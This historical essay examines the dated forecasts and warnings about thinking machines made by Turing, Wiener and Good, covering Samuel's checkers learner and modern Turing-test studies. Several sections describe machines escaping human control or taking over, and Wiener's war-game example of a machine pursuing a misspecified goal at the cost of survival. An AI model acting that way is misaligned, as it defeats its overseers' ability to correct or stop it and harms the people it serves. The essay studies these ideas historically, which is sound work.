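# Dates in the early warnings about thinking machines: Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good

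## What does a warning about thinking machines claim, and where can a date enter it?

Between 1950 and 1970, the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good each warned that machines able to learn and reason might escape human control. Each also made or repeated a forecast of when machines would reach some particular ability. Whether a missed date refutes a warning depends on what the warning claimed and which part of it the date belonged to. The warnings and forecasts sometimes appear on the same page, and readers can easily mistake them for a single claim that dangerous machines will arrive by a certain year. The warning then looks refuted if that year passes without the machine.

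### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing first made his reputation with a 1936 mathematical paper describing a "universal machine", which could do the work of any other calculating machine if given the right instructions. He worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, then designed the ACE, a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and joined the computer project at Manchester University in 1948. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda for taking machine intelligence seriously. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the warning Turing gave in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. Turing said that if a machine could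 think, it might think better than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. The warning discussed here comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), a *Science* article he adapted from a lecture of December 1959. He argued that machines can get past some of their designers' limitations and can therefore be both effective and dangerous. He thought much of the danger came from speed, because a machine may finish its task before anyone has understood what it was doing, and its operators may learn too late that they should have turned it off.

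Good was the main statistician in Turing's team at Bletchley (Banks, 1996). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that most writers date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

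### The machines they knew

The computers of 1951 were few and unreliable. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) dates the small Manchester test machine, the "Baby", to June 1948, its enlarged successor to April 1949, and the commercial version that replaced it, the Ferranti Mark 1, to February 1951. These machines kept their working memory on the faces of cathode-ray tubes, where an electron beam wrote each 0 or 1 as a spot and had to keep rewriting it before it faded. One tube held a little over a thousand digits, and Freddie Williams, who had devised the system with Tom Kilburn, wanted room for half a million. Turing used the Manchester machine for his research, and so did Britain's atomic bomb project. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the rival machine at Cambridge, told BBC listeners that they could count the world's working electronic computers on the fingers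 of one hand.

Turing did not claim that any of these deserved to be called a brain. According to Jones, he argued in the same series from the idea of the universal machine that if a brain is a sort of machine, then a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. This claim is about what engineers could eventually build, so the poor state of the Manchester memory does not count against it.

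Machines that learned already existed when Wiener and Good were writing. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built the Perceptron, which had light sensors connected to a partly random network of wiring. Burck (1964), in a long *Fortune* article called *Will the computer outwit man?*, explained that successful responses automatically strengthened the connections that had produced them, and that the device got better at recognising letters and numbers with practice. Good (1959) saw that Rosenblatt wanted the machine to sort things into classes without any precise programming, and even without people first understanding those classes.

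### How Samuel's checkers program learned

The other learning machine was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which people on both sides of the later argument drew on. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described how the program played and how it improved.

To choose a move, the program listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, going at least three moves deep and at most twenty. It could not go on to the end of the game; Burck put the number of choices in a complete search at 10⁴⁰. It therefore scored the board at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

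score = A + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Here A is the advantage in pieces, each t measures some other feature of the position, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program stored the board positions it met and the scores it calculated for them. When a later three-move search ended on a stored position, whose score already came from a search three moves further on, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played good openings but a poor middle game, and ranked as a rather better than average novice.

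The second method, which Samuel called generalization, changed the weights themselves:

1. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it went along, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game.
2. At each turn Alpha compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score that its look-ahead now produced. The look-ahead took in more of the game, so the program treated the newer score as the better estimate.
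3. If the newer score was higher, Alpha had undervalued the earlier board. Features that had counted in the board's favour then tended to gain weight, and features that had counted against it to lose weight. If the newer score was lower, the adjustment went the other way.
4. Features that proved poor guides to these corrections went to the bottom of a reserve list of 22, and others from the list took their places.
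5. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost (usually three times), the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to jolt it out of a bad line of development.

Samuel's program, Alpha, played extremely badly at the start of its first series of 28 games. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it during the third group of seven games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was better than average, though its learning was erratic. After Samuel revised the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. He warned that the trials were too short to prove the method stable. His main claim was that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. By 1964 Burck had reported that the program beat Samuel consistently.

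Wiener, who gave the time as 10 to 20 hours, concluded that such machines escape their maker's completely effective control. He thought they showed originality even in how they weighted their strategy. Samuel drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling *Fortune* that the machine beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and that it would do nothing new until a person had shown it how to proceed.

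Each could point to something true about the program. Nobody chose the final weights, but Samuel had fixed the goal and supplied the list of features, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. The term A was not part of the learning process. Samuel remarked that if the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play to lose its pieces and could only get better and better at doing so. This supports his view that the human sets the task, but it does little to answer the fear that a human might set the wrong one.

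Good cited the checkers program, but in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) he took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts" (checkers). Once engineers had done that, he thought, they could probably match a human baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for a little more.

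### Butler's machines

The idea of machines taking control was already old, and Turing and Wiener both credited it to Samuel Butler. Butler, an Englishman, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* as a young man in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". He compared the rapid improvement of machines to the evolution of species and asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", a passage that Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reproduces. He answered that machines would. They would treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and would be kind because they would still need them; Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes that part. Butler nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed.

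Butler returned to the theme in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator reaches a country that has outlawed machinery. Sci Phi Journal recounts that a man can be tried there just for owning a watch. Three chapters give the reasoning behind the law, which the narrator finds in "The Book of the Machines".

In 1951 Turing referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage among the early arguments about AI risk. Butler had set no year for the takeover. Wiener complained that the public had dismissed Butler because of an outdated idea of what a machine is. He wrote that Butler's machines had only power, whereas those of 1960 also had a certain degree of thinking and communication.

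### The five parts of a warning

Imagine an engineer who writes in 1955: "We can build a machine that does research as well as any scientist. If we build it, its owners will not be able to keep it to the tasks they set. The first one will run by 1990. Within two more years, it will be far better than every human researcher. Safeguards that could control it will take thirty years to develop."

His five sentences make five separate claims, and he could be wrong about any one of them.

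| Part | What it states | How it could fail by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility claim | People can build a machine with the given ability at all | Some obstacle rules the machine out for good, though one would have escaped its owners |
| Danger claim | Such a machine, if it existed, could escape control or do great harm | The machine arrives in 1990, races ahead, and still does only what its owners ask |
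| Arrival date | The year or period by which to expect the machine | The first one runs in 2060, and the rest happens as he described |
| Transition speed | How fast machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it | The machine stays near human level for fifty years, and its owners cannot control it even so |
| Lead time | The years needed to prepare safeguards beforehand | The safeguards take five years, or sixty |

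The first row needs a qualification. If nobody can ever build the machine, a forecast of 1990 is also wrong, and claims about the arrival date and the transition speed can only describe what would have happened if the machine had been possible. But a machine that fails to appear by 1990 may still be possible, and may still be dangerous when it comes.

Only the arrival date is a calendar date. Transition speed and lead time are lengths of time, and someone can hold firm views on both without any idea of the year the machine will arrive. The arrival date and the lead time together give a deadline. If the machine comes in 1990 and the safeguards take thirty years, work on them must begin by 1960. If it comes in 2060, the work can wait until 2030. The later date makes the case for starting at once much weaker, but it doesn't affect whether the engineer's second sentence is true.

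The real texts contain the same parts as his, less neatly arranged. Turing's broadcast warning begins "If a machine can think", which leaves feasibility open and mentions no year. Elsewhere he wrote that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, which is a claim about the speed of the transition and again gives no starting date. Wiener held that people's understanding of their machines must develop in step with the machines' performance, a demand about preparation that applies whatever the date.

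Where the three men mentioned dates, the ability being forecast matters as much as the year. In the same broadcast, Turing made a forecast for the end of the century about machines typing answers that a questioner could hardly tell from a person's. The chess forecast in Wiener's article came from his friends, and he declined to make one himself. Only Good gave a date, a few decades away, for a machine that would surpass people at everything. A date for good chess or convincing conversation is a date for danger only if one also assumes that a machine with that skill would be dangerous.

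Two questions remain. The first is whether the danger claim depends on the arrival date. To test this, one can remove the dates from each man's argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. The second is whether missed dates caused people to dismiss the warnings. That could have happened even if the logic was sound, because listeners who have seen one of a speaker's forecasts fail trust his other claims less, including those that never depended on the forecast. Showing that it happened would require evidence of critics who turned against a warning after its date had passed, and because it had passed. A critic who rejected a warning before its date must have had some other reason.

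## What dates did Turing give in 1950, 1951 and 1952?

Turing discussed the future of thinking machines in a 1950 article and in three radio programmes over the next two years. He gave three estimates of when a machine would hold its own in a typed conversation, and the last was much later than the first two. In one talk he gave no year for machines getting the upper hand over people, and in another he gave a span of a thousand years.

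### The fifty-year forecast

The 1950 article starts with a game in which an interrogator, in a separate room from a man and a woman, must work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He substituted this question for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

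Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. These computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits.

A machine meets the forecast if it misleads the interrogator in three games out of ten. The interrogator would still be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin, and a longer conversation might expose the machine every time. A machine could also meet the forecast and be useless at research or planning.

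Turing's second forecast for the end of the century was about how people would talk. He thought the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much by then that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast could prove right or wrong regardless of how the machines scored.

Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it could be in. The Manchester machine had about 2 to the power 165,000 states, giving it a capacity of about 165,000, roughly a six-thousandth of what he thought the imitation game required. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Turing leaned towards the lower values and thought most of that capacity was probably used to store visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹, at least against a blind man.

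Turing expected engineers to provide the storage and thought the machines were probably fast enough already, so the main difficulty was writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might finish it "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The arithmetic is right, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. But the fifty years is an input to this calculation, and twice as many workers would have halved the time. Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it.

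The date was Turing's own judgment. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment.

Turing wrote very little about danger in the article. One objection he considered was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so people should hope that machines cannot think. He thought this too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. Near the end he hoped that machines would "eventually" compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date.

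### Taking control "at some stage"

The warning about control comes from a radio talk of about 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) disputed the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He argued that people could build machines that simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely, including its mistakes.

Most of the talk is about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about how the machine works inside teaches it through a typewriter keyboard and uses two keys to signal pleasure and pain. The machine records its conversations and games. When it has to choose, it looks up what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. Turing thought this kind of education was essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine "within a reasonably short space of time", but he did not say how long that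 would be.

Turing then asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were a genuine possibility. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

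Turing's phrase "not take long" is vague about the speed of the transition, since it could mean a year or fifty, and "at some stage" gives no arrival date. His conclusion is conditional because he assumed for the sake of argument that the machines were possible, although he had already told the audience that he believed people could build them.

### Two timings in one broadcast

On 15 May 1951 the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow radio service, broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he spoke of turning off the power at strategic moments. He also gave a date for the imitation game and a time frame for the danger.

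Turing thought it probable that at the end of the century people would be able to program a machine to answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. He imagined something like an oral examination conducted by typewriter, and he said this was only his opinion. The 1950 article gave the same date, but this time he mentioned no five-minute limit or percentage. "Extremely difficult to guess" also sounds like a higher standard than the article's, which allowed the questioner to be right 70 per cent of the time.

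Near the end, after asking where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did, Turing said that this danger would almost certainly come within the next millennium if it came at all. That made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and something that could reasonably cause anxiety. He thought it was much closer than the danger that pigs or rats might supersede humanity. Hardly anyone would dispute that this was possible in theory, he said, but people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals' intelligence increasing much that they no longer worry about it, and they feel that it would take several million years if it happened at all.

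The comparison explains why people can accept that a danger is possible and still ignore it. Turing was claiming that the danger from machines was thousands of times nearer than the danger from rats, and near enough to be worth some worry. A thousand years from the broadcast runs to 2951, so a takeover in 1990 or in 2900 would have fitted his words equally well, and the lack of one by 2000 doesn't contradict them. His statement was precise enough for a comparison with several million years, though it may be too loose to call a forecast.

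Turing's two talks of 1951 are harder to combine. If machine thinking begins when a machine can converse convincingly, and machines outstrip people soon afterwards, the danger would arrive fairly early in the twenty-first century. Turing didn't draw that conclusion. He may have thought that a machine could succeed in a typed conversation and still be far from thinking well enough to outstrip people.

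In the May talk he also estimated that imitating anything as complicated as the brain would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, or a smaller one with better storage. By his 1950 figure for the Manchester machine's storage, a hundred of them would hold about 1.65 × 10⁷ binary digits, a sixtieth of the 10⁹ in the article. But "at least" allows for a larger machine, and Manchester had a newer computer by 1951, so this is probably a rougher statement of the same view. He again thought the program would be harder to get than the storage. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it.

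### "At least 100 years"

*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a debate between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, chaired by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Turing changed his imitation game by replacing the single interrogator with a jury, which had to judge quite a number of times, sometimes with a real man giving the answers. The machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

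The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes a much later date from this programme in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. According to the script, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. The earliest date would therefore be 2052. Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. No recording survives, but the BBC's archive has the final script, with the speakers' last changes.

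| | 1950 article | May 1951 talk | January 1952 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An average interrogator | Not stated | A jury |
| Limits on questioning | Five minutes | None mentioned | "No questions barred" |
| Standard | Right no more than 70 per cent of the time | "Extremely difficult to guess" | A "considerable proportion" of the jury taken in |
| Date | In about fifty years | End of the century | At least 100 years away |

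The dates Turing gave in 1950 and 1952 are compatible if they refer to different tests. An unprepared person chatting for five minutes is much easier to fool than a jury that may ask anything. A review of *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a collection of conference papers, supports this reading. In the collection, Robert French had argued that an interrogator could always expose a computer with questions such as how well the surname Flugly would suit a glamorous film star. The reviewers replied that Turing's 1950 forecast was careful and allowed for questions that would easily expose the machine, provided that an average interrogator was unlikely to think of them.

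The May 1951 talk fits less well, because Turing set a high standard, mentioned no limit on the questions and still chose the end of the century. Eight months later he said it would take at least a hundred years. He may have had the five-minute game in mind in May and simplified it for radio, or he may have grown more cautious afterwards. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the article was making him "excessively cautious", but that was before the May talk, so it can't explain a change after it.

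The first explanation seems more likely, though the texts don't settle it. Either way, "myth" is too strong, because Turing did predict, in print and on the air, that a machine would succeed at a version of the game by about 2000. His figure of a hundred years applied to unrestricted questioning. Both predictions were about conversation, and neither gave a date for machines taking control.

### How the end-of-century forecast turned out

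The century ended without such a machine. The BBC's *Alan Turing*, an essay for the centenary of his birth in 2012, reported that scientists had still been unable to create one that could pass Turing's test. An account published by OpenMind says that a machine first passed at the Royal Society in 2014. The program posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Proudfoot denies that it passed. She can't be objecting to the disguise, since she says Turing would have let the machine pretend to be a foreigner.

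Better evidence came from experiments on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game with several systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games when given the best of the instructions they tried. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, passed in 22 per cent. Real people passed in only 66 per cent, so participants took about a third of the humans for machines.

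The same researchers then published a controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and actual humans 67 per cent.

Turing's threshold refers to the interrogator's rate of success, so the figures must be converted to compare them with it. Participants correctly identified GPT-4 in 46 per cent of cases and humans in 67 per cent. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 56 per cent of the time, well below 70. The same calculation for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, gives 72.5 per cent. ELIZA therefore missed the threshold by less than three points, which suggests that Turing's forecast was modest.

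Turing's game had three players, and Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to that format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, 56 per cent of the time when it had the same instructions.

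The result has held up in a smaller language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games played in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. So few games can't prove that the judges were merely guessing, but they are enough to put the judges' accuracy below Turing's threshold of 70 per cent, because the top of a rough 95 per cent interval is about 65 per cent.

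On this evidence, machines met the 1950 standard by about 2024, roughly 25 years later than Turing predicted. His storage figure was less accurate. The Llama model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at one binary digit each would need about 400 times the storage he allowed. This doesn't rule out 10⁹ digits being enough, but nobody met the standard with so little.

The date in Turing's 1952 forecast has not yet arrived, and five-minute games do not test that forecast. In the 2023 study, participants who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the machine. A practised jury with unlimited time could presumably do better still.

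### Objections to the test

People disagree about what passing the Turing test shows. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that participants based their judgments mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). Jones and Bergen took this to support the idea that intelligence, narrowly conceived, is not enough to pass. They defend the test as a measure of natural communication and of deception.

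Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could pass Turing's test without thinking, by using an enormous table that contained a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's article, answers that such a table could exist only in a world very unlike this one. The objection would therefore count against the test as a definition of thinking, but Turing said in a 1952 discussion that he did not want to give a definition. Newman made a similar practical point in that discussion when he said that the Manchester machine could in principle analyse every possible game of chess, but that this would take thousands of millions of years.

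A machine might also think well and still fail the imitation game. Turing raised this objection in 1950, noting that a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called the objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. The objection matters more for the warning, because a machine could be far better than people at strategy and still sound nothing like a person. Failure at the game in 2000 would therefore have been poor evidence that machines were safe.

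### When the texts reached readers

A missed date can discredit a warning only among people who know of both. Turing published his dated forecast in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, but gave his warnings on the radio. Allan Jones reports that a Third Programme broadcast drew an estimated 90,000 listeners in 1949, and that the BBC repeated Turing's May talk on 3 July 1951. IEEE Spectrum gives a BBC estimate of about 100,000 listeners for the 1952 discussion.

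Turing delivered the *Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme produced in Manchester for the BBC's Home Service. Popular programmes on the Home Service drew a few million people, so this talk may have reached more listeners than the other two, but they had no text to consult afterwards. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, as the first in an occasional feature for documents "otherwise not readily available". The journal's notice reads "Reprinted with permission", which may mean there was an earlier printing, but it names none. According to Copeland, the two Third Programme texts were not published until 1999. His 2004 collection *The Essential Turing* included all four texts.

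For more than forty years, a library reader looking up Turing would most easily have found the article with the fifty-year forecast, which does not warn that machines might take control.

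## What dates did Wiener give, and for which dangers?

Wiener warned about two dangers and dated only one. In 1949 he guessed that automatic factories would cause a crisis of mass unemployment within ten to twenty years. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that people might lose control of learning machines, but he gave no date. The article does include his friends' forecast of when machines would play master-level chess, which a careless reader could mistake for a forecast of when the danger would arrive.

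### The factory without employees

Wiener first dated the unemployment danger in a private letter to the head of the American car workers' union, written on 13 August 1949 (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A leading industrial corporation had recently asked him whether it should go into automatic control mechanisms. On technical grounds, he would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed it readings, and its output would turn shafts and drive other equipment. Sensors would send the position of the shafts back to the computer. He was sure this would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line.

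Wiener guessed that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition in some ten to twenty years". He thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war drew workers into the armed services and industry had to replace them at once. He turned the corporation down, but he expected others to suggest the same thing to industrialists soon. He therefore offered to back Reuther whether the union chose to take part in producing the machines and keep the profits for labour, or to try to suppress the idea completely.

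Wiener took the argument to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he revised in 1954. In the revised edition he answered people who thought computers too expensive for factories. The largest cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, he argued, mainly because almost every one was a new design. He thought a standard model might cost tens of thousands, and a smaller machine good enough to control a factory only a few thousand. He expected these machines to take over "judgments of a low level" in offices as well as on the shop floor, but did not expect them in the corner grocery.

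He added that the dates were largely an economic matter, on which he was no expert. He roughly estimated that, barring violent political change or another great war, the new tools would take ten to twenty years "to come into their own". He thought a war with a power like Russia would speed this up, as the last war had sped up radar, and put the automatic age in full swing in less than five years. He compared the machines to slave labour, because anyone competing with them would have to accept the economic conditions of a slave. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the thirties seem "a pleasant joke".

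The two forecasts differ slightly, because in the letter Wiener gave a date for the crisis itself. In the book he gave a date only for the machines and then argued that unemployment would follow, so that date could be right even if the unemployment never came.

### How the automation forecast fared

Ten to twenty years after the letter is 1959 to 1969, and after the revised book it is 1964 to 1974. The war with Russia did not happen, so only these longer estimates can be checked. Others also expected rapid change. TIME reported that a speaker named Gulick estimated intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years, and that a national emergency could speed this up greatly.

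Wiener believed events had proved him right. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in August 1963 and published the next year, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital difficulty of modern society.

Later writers have judged the forecast less kindly. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the number of American industrial workers began a historic decline in the 1960s, and the first wave of automation cost more than a million factory workers their jobs. About 160,000 of them belonged to Reuther's union. But the same post finds no comparable effect on unemployment across the whole economy over the long run. The columnist Ronald Bailey is blunter. The mass unemployment that Wiener predicted did not occur, writes Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*

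Wiener was therefore roughly right about when factory workers would begin to lose their jobs, but badly wrong about how many would. One possible reason is that he was wrong about the arrival date, because the machines developed more slowly than he expected. A cheap machine that could do everything an average worker does might still affect wages as he described. Another possible reason is that he was wrong about the danger, because he didn't account for workers moving from lost jobs to work that machines do badly, some of which he had named himself. Nobody could tell in the 1960s which explanation was correct, since nobody had yet built a machine that could replace workers so completely.

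Wiener's warning does not seem to have prevented the crisis either. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that his approaches to labour leaders never led to the coordinated planning he wanted. He was a little more hopeful about employers. By 1954 he had attended two large meetings with business managers and reported that many of them understood the social dangers.

### From unemployment to loss of control

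In the 1954 edition Wiener did not expect machines to take over. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would predict how populations behave and work out the best policy for the state. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He thought the real danger was that a group of people would use it to control everyone else. He also told readers not to take Samuel Butler's foresight too seriously.

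By 1960 Wiener was complaining that the public had dismissed Butler too easily. Samuel's checkers program, which had appeared in the meantime, may partly explain why his view changed. But he had not completely changed his mind, because he had already written in the earlier book that a learning machine would "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have.

Wiener set out the new warning in the *Science* article, and its mechanism has four steps:

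1. The machine learns by adjusting its own weights, as Samuel's checkers program did. Its designer and operator then no longer have an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.
2. The machine acts faster than people can follow. It does not have to be more intelligent than they are, because speed and precision over a limited range of work are enough.
3. People work out what the machine was doing, but only afterwards. Wiener allowed that they might be able to understand every element of its behaviour sooner or later. He would not promise that they could do so within any given number of years, or even generations.
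4. Their criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car has already hit a wall.

Wiener argued that an off switch is useless to operators who do not know that they need it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly well but give him no sense of his position. The patient cannot stand up because he does not know when he is about to fall. Samuel rejected Wiener's general argument in a published reply.

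These four steps show only how people might fail to stop a machine in time. To argue that the machine would do harm, Wiener also had to assume that its goal differed from what its owners wanted, and he gave several examples of such machines.

### The war game and the bottle factory

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button in a "push-button war". Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. The weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to help much. The machine would have to learn from a war game, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

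He returned to this example in *God and Golem, Inc.* The machine would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had made survival part of the definition of victory. Wiener argued that people forget such conditions, and that no expert could correct them from experience because no one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He also suspected that people with a stake in the military would favour the lowest estimates of the damage, because generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that war was utterly self-destructive.

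The other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine does not need to be intelligent or able to learn, and six months is a very long time for a computer. The owner loses his money because the bottles pile up faster than news about sales reaches him. The example supports Wiener's claim that machines can be dangerous without surpassing people, but the damage is limited to one business.

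Wiener compared these machines to magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This warning is conditional, and it has much less force for a machine that works slowly or stops regularly so that people can inspect the results.

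In 1964 Wiener explained why it matters to inspect a machine's work along the way. People usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected, and they can turn back if something looks wrong. If the machine does this checking itself and nobody can see the result until the end, people lose the chance to turn back. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over.

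Wiener considered one technical remedy, the "failsafe" device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. For example, an engineer can design a pump to empty itself of water when it breaks down instead of exploding. Wiener thought such devices worked well against a danger people already understood, but were of very little value against one that nobody had recognised. He concluded that they might be necessary but were not a sufficient precaution.

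### "For a long time"

Wiener saw parts of this danger as already present. In 1960 he thought that automatic systems that did not learn were probably already in use for push-button war. In 1964 he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States, Russia or both were toying with using learning machines to decide when to launch.

Wiener expected people to keep some intellectual advantage for much longer. He ranked machines by level, in a loose comparison with Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which separates classes from classes of classes. A machine at the lowest level plays by a fixed policy. A machine at the next level improves its policy by studying past games, and one at a higher level would also have to judge how much of the past was still relevant. Engineers had built very successful machines of the lowest level and were beginning to build the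 second. Wiener saw no specific limit to how far this could go, and he thought it unsafe to say exactly where the brain was superior. But he expected that "for a long time at least" there would always be some level at which the brain was better, even if that level kept rising.

This cautious forecast is consistent with his warning, because a machine can be worse than people at the highest levels and still act too fast for them at a lower one. He also thought that the danger would grow as machines improved. He wrote that slaveholders had wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As machines came to operate at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw would come "nearer and nearer", though Wiener did not say how near it was.

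Wiener compared brains and computers again in *God and Golem, Inc.* The smallest transistor he could obtain had about a million times the volume of a brain cell, so a computer with the powers of a brain would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. He thought the brain's chief advantage was its ability to work with vague ideas, which "the mechanical computers of the present day" could hardly handle. The words "present day" leave open what later computers might do, and he again gave no year.

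Wiener was more definite about translation. He saw no prospect "in the predictable future" that linguists would produce rules good enough for a machine to translate reliably by itself. He thought the best hope was for an expert translator to teach a machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine might eventually learn enough to work without the teacher, apart from an occasional refresher course.

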